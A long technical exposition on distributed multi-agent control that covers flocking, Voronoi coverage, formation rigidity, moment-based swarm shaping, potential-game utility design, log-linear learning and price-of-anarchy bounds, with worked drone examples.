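A flock has to agree on a velocity while its members keep a safe distance from each other. Reynolds's animated birds did this with three rules, but without a proof. In 2003, Tanner, Jadbabaie and Pappas, in *Stable Flocking of Mobile Agents, Part I*, supplied one for agents that control their acceleration and have a fixed set of neighbours:

acceleration of agent i = Σ_j (v_j − v_i) − Σ_j (gradient of P(r_ij) at agent i's position).

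Both sums run over the agent's neighbours. The first brings the agent's velocity closer to theirs. In the second, P is an artificial energy that depends on the distance r_ij between two agents. It is lowest at the desired distance, grows without limit as the agents move apart, and becomes infinite if they touch. The agents therefore behave as if joined by springs.

The Lyapunov function is the total energy W, the sum of ½|v_i|² over all agents and P(r_ij) over all links. The springs convert one kind of energy into the other without changing the total, while matching velocities works like friction:

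dW/dt = −(sum over links of |v_i − v_j|²).

So W falls until all the velocities are equal. Because W never rises and a collision between two linked agents would take infinite energy, they cannot collide. Suppose two drones of unit mass start at their desired distance, where P = 0, and fly in the same direction at 3 and 5 metres per second. W is then 17. The forces between them are equal and opposite, so their mean speed stays at 4 and their kinetic energy cannot fall below 16. P therefore cannot exceed 1, which limits how close or far apart they can get.

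The proof assumes that the graph is connected and never changes, so it does not cover agents that fly out of range. Agents without a link between them can also collide, because neither responds to the other. Tanner and colleagues point out that the rule guarantees safety for the whole group only if every agent has a link to every other. The final spacing is less certain than the common velocity. According to the theorem, the agents' potentials reach a minimum, but the proof shows only that the forces on each agent balance. They can also balance in a poor arrangement, such as three agents in a line when a triangle would have less energy.

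In 2006, Reza Olfati-Saber analysed flocks in which the links between agents depend on distance. With only spring forces and velocity matching, these flocks often broke into fragments, because groups that drift out of range exert no force on each other. Olfati-Saber added a third term that pulls each agent towards a moving target. This holds the group together, but every agent must know the target's position and velocity, shared information that the original rule did not need.

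Felipe Cucker and Steve Smale (2007) instead let every agent influence every other at any distance, with a weight of K/(1 + r²)^β that falls as the distance r grows. They proved that for β below 1/2, the velocities always converge and the group stays together. Later proofs extended this guarantee to β = 1/2. For β above 1/2, both outcomes depend on the starting positions and velocities.

Two drones flying apart along a line show why the rate of decay matters. Let r be the gap between them and s the speed at which it grows. Each drone adjusts its velocity towards the other's, so

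ds/dt = −2K · s/(1 + r²)^β.

Since dr/dt = s, dividing one equation by the other gives

ds/dr = −2K/(1 + r²)^β.

The speed that the drones lose as the gap widens is therefore the area under a fixed curve. With K = 1, β = 1 and a starting gap of 0, the total area is π. Drones that start separating at a speed of 2 stop at a gap of 1.56. At a starting speed of 4, they can lose only 3.14, so they keep separating forever at about 0.86. With β = 1/2 the area is infinite, so the drones always stop separating. The gap grows to 3.6 for a starting speed of 4, but to about 11,000 for a starting speed of 20, so a guarantee of flocking can be of little practical use.

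Real sensors have a maximum range, beyond which the influence is zero. The area under the influence curve is then finite, whatever the curve's shape, so drones that fly apart fast enough will always move out of each other's range. Cucker and Smale's rule also does not prevent collisions.

### Covering an area

To watch over an area, the agents have to spread out. The standard method comes from a 2004 paper by Cortés, Martínez, Karatas and Bullo. Let φ(q) be the importance of watching point q, and suppose that the quality of observation falls with the square of the distance to the nearest agent. The shared cost is

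H = Σ_i ∫ |q − p_i|² φ(q) dq,

where p_i is agent i's position and each integral runs over agent i's Voronoi cell, the ground closest to that agent. Each agent repeatedly moves towards the centroid of its own cell, the average position of the ground there weighted by importance.

Two steps show that this lowers H. First keep the cells fixed. For a cell with total importance M and centroid c,

∫ |q − p|² φ dq = ∫ |q − c|² φ dq + M|p − c|².

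The cross term vanishes because c is the average of q over the cell. Only the last term depends on the agent's position, so moving the agent from p to c lowers H by M|p − c|². Redrawing the cells around the new positions then assigns each point to its nearest agent, which can lower H further but cannot raise it. H is therefore a Lyapunov function.

Suppose two drones watch a 10 km stretch of road where every point is equally important. They start at 1 km and 5 km, so the border between their cells is at 3 km.

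| | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Border | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 3 | 47.33 |
| Drones move to their centroids | 1.5 | 6.5 | 3 | 30.83 |
| Border moves | 1.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 25.83 |
| Limit after many steps | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 20.83 |

The same idea solves the problem of spacing drones evenly around a fire. Martínez and colleagues show that the drones spread out evenly if each flies to the midpoint of its own cell, which reaches halfway to the neighbour on each side. If four drones have gaps of 1, 3, 1 and 3 km and all move at once, every gap becomes 2 km in a single step. In general, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of drones. If each drone instead flew to the midpoint between its two neighbours, the gaps in this example would alternate forever between 1, 3, 1, 3 km and 3, 1, 3, 1 km.

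The method also adapts when agents drop out, because their neighbours' cells expand into the gap. In one simulation, four of 20 agents fail after the group has settled, and the other 16 spread out to cover the area left uncovered.

From any start, the agents approach arrangements in which each is at the centroid of its own cell, but such an arrangement need not be the best one. Suppose two drones watch a rectangle 12 km wide and 10 km high, with equal importance everywhere. They can be at their centroids with the rectangle divided into either left and right halves or top and bottom halves. The squared distance to the nearest drone, integrated over the rectangle, is 1,360 km⁴ for left and right halves and 1,690 km⁴, or 24% more, for top and bottom halves. If the drones in the top and bottom halves shift slightly sideways in opposite directions, the border tilts and each centroid shifts the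 same way as its drone, but only 96% as far, so the drones gradually return to the worse arrangement. In a rectangle more than about 1.22 times as wide as it is high, the centroids would shift farther than the drones, and the drones would move away from that arrangement.

One remedy is a boosting function, which temporarily changes the forces on trapped agents so that they move away and can settle somewhere better. *A Generalized Voronoi Graph based Coverage Control Approach for Non-Convex Environment* (2026) mentions this technique but deals mainly with obstacles, because an agent's centroid might lie inside a building. Its method assigns and guides robots using a network of paths that run midway between obstacles, and it includes a proof that the workload balancing converges. *Finite-State Decentralized Policy-Based Control With Guaranteed Ground Coverage* (2026) reviews extensions to robots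 with different sensors, sizes and top speeds. For robots with different sensors or sizes, the guarantees it lists also cover only convergence to critical points, where no small move improves the cost to first order, or to local optima.

The centroid rule is hard to follow with limited range, because an agent must know its whole cell and the agents that border it may be far away. Martínez and colleagues avoid this by changing the objective to the total importance of the ground within a sensing radius R of at least one agent. An agent then only needs to know about others within 2R. Each piece of its sensing circle that lies in its own cell pulls it outwards in proportion to the importance of the ground there. If the ground along the circle is equally important everywhere, an agent moves right when another agent's circle overlaps its own on the left. When no other circle overlaps its own, the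 pulls cancel and it stays where it is, even if a valuable area lies unwatched just beyond its range.

### Covering the same point more than once

Voronoi cells assign each point to one agent, which leaves the point unwatched if that agent fails. Guitouni and Becker (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Coverage for Robot Swarms*, consider sites that each need one, two or three robots. A robot chooses where to go and how large a disk to sense, and the team tries to minimise the total area of the disks. The robots work in three phases:

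1. They spread out from a grid using the centroid rule, with each robot moving to the average position of the sites nearest to it.
2. For each site that too few robots are watching, neighbouring robots compare how much larger their disks would have to become to include it. The one with the smallest increase takes the site. Neighbours then swap sites if this reduces the total area.
3. Each robot drops sites that enough of its neighbours already cover, and shrinks its disk.

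Guitouni and Becker do not prove that the method converges, either locally or globally, so the evidence for it comes from simulations. On two sets of test problems in a square 100 metres wide, every site got enough robots, but the total area averaged 46% above the optimum on one set and 69% on the other. A central solver found the optimum but took up to 2,053 seconds, while the local method took less than 5. When 70 new sites appeared during a mission, the central solver took 82 seconds to replan, and the local method was 29 times as fast.

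Much of the excess area arises because robots cannot hear all the others covering the same sites. A robot that can sense a site 40 metres away but hear other robots only up to 20 metres away may not know that others are already covering the site, so it enlarges its disk unnecessarily. Guitouni and Becker conclude that the communication range must be at least as long as the sensing range. In their tests, the method failed when the communication range was below 15 metres. The robots also need to know the size of the team and have distinct numbers, which determine where on the grid they start, so the method would not work as it stands for anonymous agents.

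### Holding a shape

How hard it is to hold a formation depends largely on what the agents can measure. In *A survey of multi-agent formation control*, Oh, Park and Ahn (2015) distinguish three approaches and find that agents with better sensors need fewer links to one another.

| What the agents control | What each agent must sense | Links needed |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Its own position on a shared map | None in principle |
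| Displacements | Its neighbours' relative positions, using a shared compass direction | A connected graph |
| Distances | Its neighbours' relative positions in its own private frame | A rigid graph |

With position control, each drone flies to its own place on the map. This is simple, but if a gust holds one drone back, the others carry on without it unless the designer adds links between them.

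Displacement control is a form of averaging. Suppose drone 2 should be 100 metres east of drone 1. If each drone subtracts its intended offset from its actual position, the formation is correct exactly when all the results are equal. As long as the drones agree on which way is east, they can run an averaging rule on these results, and the earlier convergence proofs apply from any starting positions.

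A compass error can make a formation drift even when the spacing looks almost perfect. Suppose each drone corrects its position at a speed equal to the error it measures, and drone 2's compass is wrong by 10°. The drones settle 99.6 metres apart, but their measured errors can never both be zero, so the pair drifts across the map at 8.7 metres per second.

A shared direction also affects which shapes robots can form. Suppose four robots stand at the corners of a square, with each one's private axes turned to match its corner. As in leader election, their views match, so if they always act together, they can never form anything less symmetrical than a square. Suzuki and Yamashita proved that anonymous robots can form only two kinds of pattern from every starting arrangement: a single point and a regular polygon with one robot at each corner. If the robots' axes point the same way, robots with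 memory can form any pattern.

### Rigidity and wrong shapes

Distance control requires no compass, but the distances have to determine the shape. Four drones that hold only the four sides of a square can shift into a diamond without changing any of those distances. Holding one diagonal as well prevents this. A graph is rigid if every smooth motion that preserves the length of every link moves or turns the formation as a whole.

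A rigid formation of n agents in the plane needs at least 2n − 3 links. The agents have 2n coordinates, three of which describe where the formation is and which way it faces, and the links have to fix the rest. Four drones therefore need at least five links, and five drones need seven. The links must also be in the right places. If four drones have all six possible links between them and a fifth is linked to only one of them, there are seven links, but the fifth drone can still swing around. Gerard Laman proved in 1970 that a graph with exactly 2n − 3 links is rigid, for almost all positions in the plane, if and only if no group of k agents has more than 2k − 3 links within it, for any k of two or more. In this example, the group of four has six links, one more than the condition allows.

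A rigid graph can allow more than one shape. Two triangles that share a side form a rigid graph, but one can fold over onto the other without changing any of the five lengths. In a square with one diagonal, the fold puts the fourth drone on top of the second. The drones cannot move gradually from one shape to the other while keeping these distances, but they may start closer to the wrong one. A sixth link, along the other diagonal, rules out the folded square. Distances alone cannot distinguish a formation from its mirror image.

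A common rule makes each agent reduce the errors in its squared distances:

dp_i/dt = Σ_j (|p_i − p_j|² − d_ij²)(p_j − p_i),

where d_ij is the desired distance. The agent moves towards neighbours that are too far away and away from those that are too close. This is again a downhill rule, so the total error never rises, but the agents can stop in the wrong shape in two ways. In the folded shape, every linked distance is correct, so nothing makes the agents leave. They can also stop where the errors are not zero but their effects cancel. Suppose three drones should form a triangle with sides of 100 metres but start in a straight line. All the forces act along the line, so the drones can never leave it. They settle 57.7 metres apart, with 115.5 metres between the outer two, and none of the three distances is right. A slight sideways push on the middle drone is enough to free them, because its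 neighbours are too close and it keeps moving away from them. No such push frees the folded square.

Distance control is therefore usually safe only when the agents start near the right shape, whereas displacement control works from any starting position. Distance control is also sensitive to sensor errors. Belabbas and colleagues showed in 2012 that if two linked agents disagree slightly about the distance between them, the whole formation can fly in circles. With displacement control, a compass error made the pair drift in a straight line instead.

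### Shapes without assigned places

All three approaches give each agent a particular place in the formation. Chen and Garcia de Marina (2026), in *Distributed Shaping of Robot Swarms Through Spatial Moments of Arbitrary Order*, specify only how the group as a whole is distributed. A moment is an average of products of the agents' coordinates. The first-order moments give the centre of the swarm, the second-order ones give its spread in each direction, the third-order ones describe how lopsided it is, and higher orders add finer detail.

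Correcting one moment normally disturbs the others. Chen and Garcia de Marina avoid this by removing from each correction whatever would change a lower-order moment. In one dimension, let w be an agent's distance from the centre of the swarm, positive on one side and negative on the other, in units of the standard deviation. Let S be the average of w³, which measures lopsidedness, and E the amount by which S exceeds its target. Each agent then moves at the speed

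−k · E · (w² − 1 − S·w),

where k sets how strongly it responds. The w² term changes the lopsidedness, and the other two terms keep the centre and the spread fixed. Take five drones at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 km with a target of 0.5. S is 0 at first, so E is −0.5. With k = 1, the two outer drones start moving to the right at 0.5, the middle one to the left at 0.5 and the other two to the left at 0.25. These speeds add up to zero, so the centre does not move. The tail on the right grows longer and the one on the left shorter.

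In a simulation, 350 agents with few links formed the outline of an aeroplane by matching moments up to the tenth order. The theorems guarantee only local convergence, meaning that the errors shrink exponentially if the swarm starts close enough to a suitable arrangement that already has the right moments. The simulated swarm started without any structure, so its success is encouraging, but the proof does not cover it. Agents can also match all the chosen moments and still form a different shape, because a finite list of moments does not determine every position.

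The local version needs a fixed connected graph, a shared compass direction and estimates that settle much faster than the agents move. Each agent learns the moments by averaging with its neighbours, and the messages grow quickly as the shape becomes more detailed. Chen and Garcia de Marina's formula gives nine numbers per message for a swarm in the plane that controls moments up to the third order, and 170 for one that controls them up to the tenth. A team with little bandwidth may therefore be limited to a much cruder shape.

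## Designing agents' objectives as a game, from 2007

Rules for gathering, flocking and covering an area each needed their own convergence proof. Jason Marden, Gürdal Arslan and Jeff Shamma developed a more general method, which Marden (2007) applied in a dissertation to sensor coverage, consensus, network routing and Sudoku. The designer first gives each agent a utility function that it can evaluate from local information, then adds a learning rule by which agents change their actions in response to their utilities. The aim is for the group to reach an equilibrium, a joint action from which no agent can raise its utility by changing only its own action.

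The method is meant for cooperative agents. *Distributed control and game design* (Paccagnan, 2018) treats these separately from self-interested agents. A cooperative agent will follow any learning rule the designer installs, including one that sometimes lowers its own utility.

### Potential games

A game is a potential game if a single function Φ of the joint action accounts for every agent's gains. Whenever agent i switches from action a to action b and the others keep theirs,

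U_i(b, others) − U_i(a, others) = Φ(b, others) − Φ(a, others).

Suppose the agents move one at a time, and only when a move raises the mover's utility. Each move then raises Φ by as much as it raises that utility, so the group can never return to an earlier joint action. With finitely many joint actions, the moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium, where no agent has an improving move. Φ acts as a Lyapunov function with the sign reversed, increasing with each move instead of decreasing.

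The simplest way to get the right Φ is to pay each agent its marginal contribution:

U_i = W(all agents) − W(all agents except i),

where W is the group's objective. The second term does not depend on what agent i does, so it cancels when we compare two of agent i's actions. The change in U_i therefore equals the change in W, and W itself is the potential.

Suppose two drones each choose between watching area A, worth 10, and area B, worth 6. A second drone in the same area adds nothing.

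| Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Value to the team | Drone 1's utility | Drone 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A | B | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| B | A | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| B | B | 6 | 0 | 0 |

From any starting position, the team needs at most one move to reach a split worth 16. Other utilities can lead to worse results. If B were worth 4 and drones in the same area shared that area's value equally, two drones at A would get 5 each and neither would leave for B. With marginal contributions as utilities, one would leave because it would gain 4.

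*Cooperative Control and Potential Games* (Marden, Arslan and Shamma, 2009) also treats consensus as a game. If W is minus the disagreement function, which sums the squared differences over all links, then an agent's marginal contribution to W is minus the sum of squared differences between it and its neighbours. An agent with this contribution as its utility does best by moving to its neighbours' average, so the choice of utility produces an averaging rule.

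### When local utilities exist

An agent may be unable to compute its marginal contribution. *Communication-Free Distributed Coverage for Networked Systems* (2015) points out that agents can cover the same ground while out of each other's sensing range, so they need explicit communication even to compute their current utilities.

Three drones are in a line, with drone 2 linked to both of the others, and each chooses between the same areas A and B. If drone 1 moves from B to A while drone 2 is at B, the team gains 10 when drone 3 is at B and nothing when drone 3 is at A. Drone 1 cannot tell where drone 3 is. Some other utility, based only on the actions of drones 1 and 2, might give the same potential.

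Liu, Wang and Cheng (2016), in *Game Theoretic Control of Multi-Agent Systems*, give an exact test for finite games. Neighbour-only utilities with potential W exist if and only if, for every agent i, we can write

W(all actions) = c_i(actions of i and its neighbours) + d_i(actions of everyone except i).

The function c_i is then agent i's utility. Each joint action gives one linear equation, and the unknowns are the values of c_i and d_i. Drone 1 has eight equations, with four unknown values of c₁ and four of d₁. They have a solution only if, for each choice by drone 2, switching drone 1's action changes W by the same amount whatever drone 3 does. In this example the change is 10 or 0 depending on what drone 3 does, so no such utility exists, and the designer has to add a link or change the objective.

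An objective that is a sum over links always passes the test. For example, if the objective is to maximise the number of linked pairs flying the same way round the fire, each drone's utility can be the number of its neighbours flying in the same direction as it.

Li, He and colleagues (2018), in *Potential Games Design Using Local Information*, turn the test into an algorithm that computes the utilities. The number of equations grows quickly as agents are added. Their example has three agents with nine positions each, which makes 729 joint actions, but ten such agents would have about 3.5 billion. Coordination is also easy in this example, because the objective counts the agents at a prescribed corner of a room, so each agent's contribution depends only on its own position.

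Na Li and Jason Marden avoided the problem for continuous actions, such as positions or speeds, by adding state variables to the game that hold each agent's estimate of every agent's action. An agent's utility depends only on its own and its neighbours' estimates. It is higher when the estimated joint actions are good for the group and lower when neighbours' estimates disagree.

The mean of the agents' estimates always equals the true value. Suppose three drones all correctly estimate that drone 3 is at 0, and drone 3 then moves to 6 metres. It raises its own estimate by three times as much, to 18, so the mean of the three estimates is 6. Exchanges between neighbours preserve that mean, as averaging with Metropolis weights does, so if the three estimates agree, they agree at 6. According to Li and colleagues, this approach can provide local utilities for any objective, which is not guaranteed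 with finite action sets. However, each agent has to store and update estimates for the whole group. Liu, Wang and Cheng also use added states for changing networks with finite actions, but their test for local utilities still has to be passed.

### Log-linear learning

Agents that improve their choices one at a time can get stuck at a poor equilibrium. Suppose drone 1 can watch area A, worth 10, or area C, worth 9, while drone 2 can watch A or area D, worth 1. If drone 1 is at A and drone 2 is at D, the team gets 11. Either drone would lose 1 by switching alone, so both stay, even though the team would get 19 with drone 1 at C and drone 2 at A.

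Log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume analysed in 1993, lets agents escape a poor equilibrium by sometimes choosing actions that lower their utility. At each step, one agent chosen at random picks an action with probability proportional to exp(utility/T), where T is called the temperature. The agent nearly always picks its best action when T is low, and picks almost evenly among its actions when T is high.

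The long-run behaviour has an exact formula. Let x and y be joint actions that differ only in agent i's action. If there are n agents, the probability of moving from x to y in one step is

P(x→y) = (1/n) · exp(U_i(y)/T) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(utility/T) over all of agent i's actions. Z is the same for the move back, since the other agents have not changed anything. Dividing one probability by the other gives

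P(x→y) / P(y→x) = exp((U_i(y) − U_i(x))/T) = exp((Φ(y) − Φ(x))/T).

Let each joint action x have probability π(x) proportional to exp(Φ(x)/T). Then π(x)P(x→y) = π(y)P(y→x), so equal probability flows in both directions between every such pair, and π does not change. The agents can get from any joint action to any other, and they sometimes stay where they are, so the probabilities approach π wherever the agents start.

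For the two drones that choose between areas worth 10 and 6, the long-run probabilities are:

| Outcome | Value | T = 2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone in each area | 16 | 97.3% | 68.6% |
| Both at A | 10 | 2.4% | 18.8% |
| Both at B | 6 | 0.3% | 12.6% |

As T falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the joint actions with the highest Φ. With marginal-contribution utilities, these joint actions are the best for the group.

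However, at any positive temperature, every joint action keeps recurring, including the worst. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms*, limit the noise by having each agent pick at random only among actions whose utility is within β of its best. In the example with areas A, C and D, if the drones accept losses of up to 2, drone 1 can move from A to C, after which drone 2 moves to A. Either drone would then lose 9 by switching, so the team stays at 19 permanently.

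Their theorems so far cover only two agents with marginal-contribution utilities and an objective that extra actions never reduce but increase by less and less. If the objective is scaled so that the best outcome is worth 1, then with β = 0.1 every recurring joint action is worth at least 0.35, and at least one of them is worth more than 0.6. With β = 0, both bounds are 0.5, the known lower bound for equilibria in these games.

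### Simultaneous and limited moves

The formula for π depends on agents taking turns. If both drones start at A and move at the same time, each sees that B would add 6, so both go to B. Both then see that A would add 10, so they go back. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) shows that this is typical of two-player potential games with random payoffs and enough actions, where simultaneous best replies quickly fall into a cycle of length two. In the paper's simulations with three or more players, the same rule quickly reached an equilibrium with high probability.

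Random choices do not fix the two-drone case. If both drones use log-linear learning with T = 2 and update at every step, the long-run probability of a split drops from 97% to 50%, the same as if each drone tossed a coin, and lowering T does not help. *Revisiting log-linear learning* (Marden and Shamma, 2012) examines how far a designer can relax the original assumptions. For example, agents can decide independently when to update, as long as updates are rare enough that they seldom coincide.

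Limited moves cause a different problem. Suppose a drone patrols three equally valuable cells in a row, and at each step it can only stay or move to an adjacent cell. It should spend a third of its time in each cell. Under plain log-linear learning, it chooses between two cells when it is at an end and among three when it is in the middle, so Z is no longer the same for a move and its reverse. The drone therefore spends 3/7 of its time in the middle and 2/7 at each end. With several agents, such distortions can make the group favour a worse outcome even at a low temperature.

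Binary log-linear learning corrects this. The agent considers one randomly chosen move and compares it only with its current action. In the version Li and colleagues describe, it proposes each available move with probability 1/w, where w is the largest number of options at any position, and otherwise stays. For the three cells, w is 3, so the drone is as likely to propose moving from the end to the middle as from the middle to that end. The long-run distribution is again proportional to exp(Φ/T). Every move must be reversible, which rules out a drone that can fly only one way round a circuit, and a series of moves must connect any two positions.

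### When payoffs are hidden or messages are noisy

Both rules require an agent to know what payoff it would get from an action it has not taken. In a payoff-based version, the agent tries a new action for one step, then chooses between the old and new actions according to the payoffs it received. The comparison is misleading if another agent experiments at the same time, so experiments have to be rare, which makes learning slow.

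*Distributed coverage games for mobile visual sensor networks* (2010) applies this idea to mobile cameras that remember only their own recent actions and payoffs, and proves that one of its rules converges in probability to the best coverage. In *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*, Marden, Young and colleagues (2009) study weakly acyclic games, a broader class than potential games. In these games, every joint action has at least one sequence of single-agent improvements that leads to an equilibrium, although other sequences may cycle.

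*Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies agents that choose between two actions and try to match their neighbours. If noisy radio links make each message wrong with probability p, and agents average over many copies of it, the long-run distribution is exactly that of log-linear learning at a higher temperature, T/(1 − 2p). With 10% of messages wrong, the effective temperature is 25% higher. For 100 drones in a ring with T = 0.5, this lowers the expected number of matching links from about 88 to 83.

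There is no such formula for agents that treat a single noisy message as true. In simulations with 100 agents, they coordinated about as well as the averaging agents at T = 2, but clearly worse at T = 0.5. Sending each message five to ten times and averaging the copies gave most of the possible gain. A majority vote over five copies instead reduces the error rate itself, from 10% to under 1%.

### The price in time

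A low temperature makes the best outcome more likely in the long run, but the agents take longer to approach that long-run behavior. In the example with areas A, C and D, the drones take about 8 steps on average to get from the poor equilibrium to the best one when T = 1. When T = 0.1, they take about 44,000, because a drone accepts a loss of 1 only about once in 22,000 opportunities. The lower temperature barely helps here, since the best outcome already has a long-run probability of 99.9% at T = 1.

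Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, gave the first bound on this time for potential games in general. They scale Φ to lie between 0 and 1 and ask when its expected value comes within ε of the maximum. For n agents with A actions each, the number of steps is at most about

n² · A⁵ · exp(4/T),

apart from a constant and some logarithms. The temperature must also be low enough for the best outcomes to dominate. If the second-best value of Φ falls short of the best by Δ, and ε is smaller than Δ, then 1/T has to be about log(Aⁿ/ε)/Δ. The bound is therefore polynomial in 1/ε for a fixed Δ, where earlier bounds for special classes of games were exponential. But with Δ = 0.2, halving ε still multiplies it by about a million.

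The bound is useless as a forecast. For two agents with four actions each, a single best outcome, Δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the full formula gives about 10⁵⁹ steps, although the agents could try all 16 joint actions in a minute. The true time may be far shorter, and Maddux and colleagues leave matching lower bounds to future work. They also prove a bound for binary log-linear learning that is only eight times as large, even though an agent compares two actions per step instead of all of them, so the original bound may be too loose.

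Some of the slowness is unavoidable. Finding a near-maximum of an arbitrary potential is NP-complete, so no learning rule is likely to be fast in every game. Learning can be much faster in games with special structure, such as those with interchangeable agents, where only the number choosing each action matters. A hundred drones choosing between two areas have 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions but only 101 possible counts. When agents are interchangeable and the number of actions and Δ are fixed, the bound is polynomial in the number of agents.

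Agents can converge much faster when the problem is smooth and actions are continuous. In *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026), each agent repeatedly adjusts its action in the direction that raises its own utility fastest. If the designer adds a small term that makes the utilities smooth and strictly concave, the agents converge exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium. At that point, no agent could gain more than a small amount in the original game by changing only its own action. If the utilities have sharp corners, convergence becomes sublinear, so each further digit of accuracy takes more steps than the last.

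These rates assume that an agent can work out which changes to its action would increase its utility. An agent that sees only the cost it has just incurred has to learn this by experiment, while the other agents keep changing its environment. According to *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026), finite-time guarantees for such independent learners are considerably harder to obtain than convergence, even in games with a potential.

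## How good the outcome can be when objectives are local, from 2009

Log-linear learning may take a very long time to lead agents out of a poor equilibrium. A designer can instead look for utilities under which even the worst equilibrium is fairly good, so that it matters less which one the agents reach.

Researchers know most about this for covering problems. In the simplest version, each agent picks one area from its own list of options. An area's value counts once if at least one agent is there, and extra agents add nothing. An agent knows what its own options are worth and how many agents are at each, but nothing about areas it cannot choose. Its utility is

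(value of its area) × f(number of agents there).

The designer chooses the shares f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, with f(1) = 1 and no share larger than the one before. The designer must fix them before knowing the map, the values or the agents' options. These games all have a potential function, so an equilibrium always exists.

Two ratios measure how good the equilibria are. The price of anarchy is the value of the worst equilibrium divided by the value of the best possible outcome. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Despite the names, higher is better, and 100% is optimal. For a given f, each figure is the lowest ratio over all covering problems, so a particular problem can do better than the figure but not worse.

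### Why the team's own objective guarantees only half

When every agent's utility is the team's whole objective, which seems a natural choice, the agents can settle on an outcome half as good as the best one. Suppose drone 1 can watch A or B, each worth 1, and drone 2 can watch A or a worthless area C. If drone 1 is at A and drone 2 is at C, the team gets 1. Drone 1 would add nothing by moving to B, and drone 2 would add nothing by joining drone 1 at A, so both stay. The team could get 2 with drone 1 at B and drone 2 at A. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, the guarantee with this utility is exactly 50% of the best possible value.

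Marginal contributions have the same equilibria and therefore the same weakness. In a covering problem they can be computed from local information alone, and they correspond to f(1) = 1 and f(k) = 0 for every k > 1.

Equal shares, with f(j) = 1/j, fail in a different way. Suppose ten drones can all watch an area worth 1, and each also has a private area worth 0.09. Each drone's share of the shared area is at least 0.1, so all ten choose it. The team gets 1 instead of 1.81, and with more drones its total can fall toward 50% of the best possible.

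### Gairing's rule

Martin Gairing found shares in 2009 that do better. Gairing (2010), in *Covering Games*, starts from a bound on how much an equilibrium can miss:

1. At an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to the area it would watch in the best outcome. Add up these conditions over all agents. An area with j agents at the equilibrium contributes at most its value times j·f(j) to what the agents have now, and at least its value times f(j + 1) to what they could switch to if the best outcome includes it.
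2. An area that the equilibrium misses has j = 0, so it counts at its full value among the things the agents could switch to. The total missed value therefore cannot exceed what is left of the agents' current utilities after subtracting the f(j + 1) terms.
3. Let χ be a number such that j·f(j) − f(j + 1) ≤ χ for every j. Then the best outcome is worth at most 1 + χ times the equilibrium, and the guarantee is 1/(1 + χ).

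The designer wants χ to be as small as possible. By the condition in step 3, f(2) must be at least 1 − χ, f(3) at least 2f(2) − χ, f(4) at least 3f(3) − χ, and so on. With χ = 0.5 these lower limits are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 3.5, which is impossible because the shares may not rise. The smallest value that works for any number of agents is 1/(e − 1), or about 0.582, with the shares

f(j) = (j − 1)! · (e − 1/0! − 1/1! − … − 1/(j − 1)!) / (e − 1).

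The guarantee is then 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

| | f(2) | f(3) | f(4) | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| Gairing's rule | 0.418 | 0.254 | 0.180 | 63.2% | 63.2% |

In the example with A, B and C, drone 2 now gains 0.418 by joining drone 1 at A, even though this move adds nothing for the team by itself. The move lowers drone 1's utility from 1 to 0.418, so drone 1 leaves for B, and the team gets 2.

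No other choice of f can raise the guarantee. Suppose areas X, Y and Z are each worth 1. Drone 1 can watch only X, drone 2 can watch X or Y, and drone 3 can watch Y or Z. With drones 1 and 2 at X and drone 3 at Y, drone 2 gets f(2) whether it stays or moves, and drone 3 gets f(1) either way. So the drones can stop there, covering 2 out of a possible 3, whatever f is. In a larger example of the same kind, with 11 areas, they can stop at 7 out of 11, and in still larger ones the fraction approaches 1 − 1/e.

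In the worst case, a fast central algorithm can't guarantee a better outcome than the local rules do. Even when all agents have the same options, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible value unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. With unlimited time, a central computer could find the best outcome by trying every combination, which agents with only local information can't guarantee.

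The guarantee applies once the agents have reached an equilibrium, and reaching one can also take a long time. If the values are whole numbers with a modest total, Gairing bounds the number of improving moves after setting the shares to zero for very large crowds. This change lowers the guarantee slightly. When values can be arbitrarily large, finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a local optimum in a wide range of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

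### A better worst case makes the best case worse

Suppose A is worth 1 and D is worth 0.4. Drone 1 can watch only A, and drone 2 can watch either. Under Gairing's rule, drone 2 gets 0.418 at A and 0.4 at D, so it joins drone 1 at A. This is the only equilibrium, and the team gets 1 instead of the 1.4 it would get if drone 2 watched D. Under marginal contributions, drone 2 would get nothing at A, so it would go to D.

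Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that every choice of f involves this conflict. If the price of anarchy is at least α, where α is more than 1/2, the price of stability is at most

1 / (1 + M),

where M is the largest value, over j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, of

(j − 1) · (j − 1)! · [1 − (1/α − 1) · (1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/(j − 1)!)].

For α = 0.6, the expression is 1/3 at j = 2, zero at j = 1 and j = 3, and negative after that. So M is 1/3, and a designer who insists on 60% in the worst case can guarantee at most 75% for the best equilibrium.

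The example with A and D shows where the 75% comes from. A worst-case guarantee of 60% requires χ to be at most 2/3, and therefore f(2) to be at least 1/3. If D is worth just under 1/3, drone 2 prefers to share A, and the team gets 1 out of about 1.33, or 75%. Raising α to 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, lowers the price of stability to the same value. A price of stability of 100% limits the price of anarchy to 50%.

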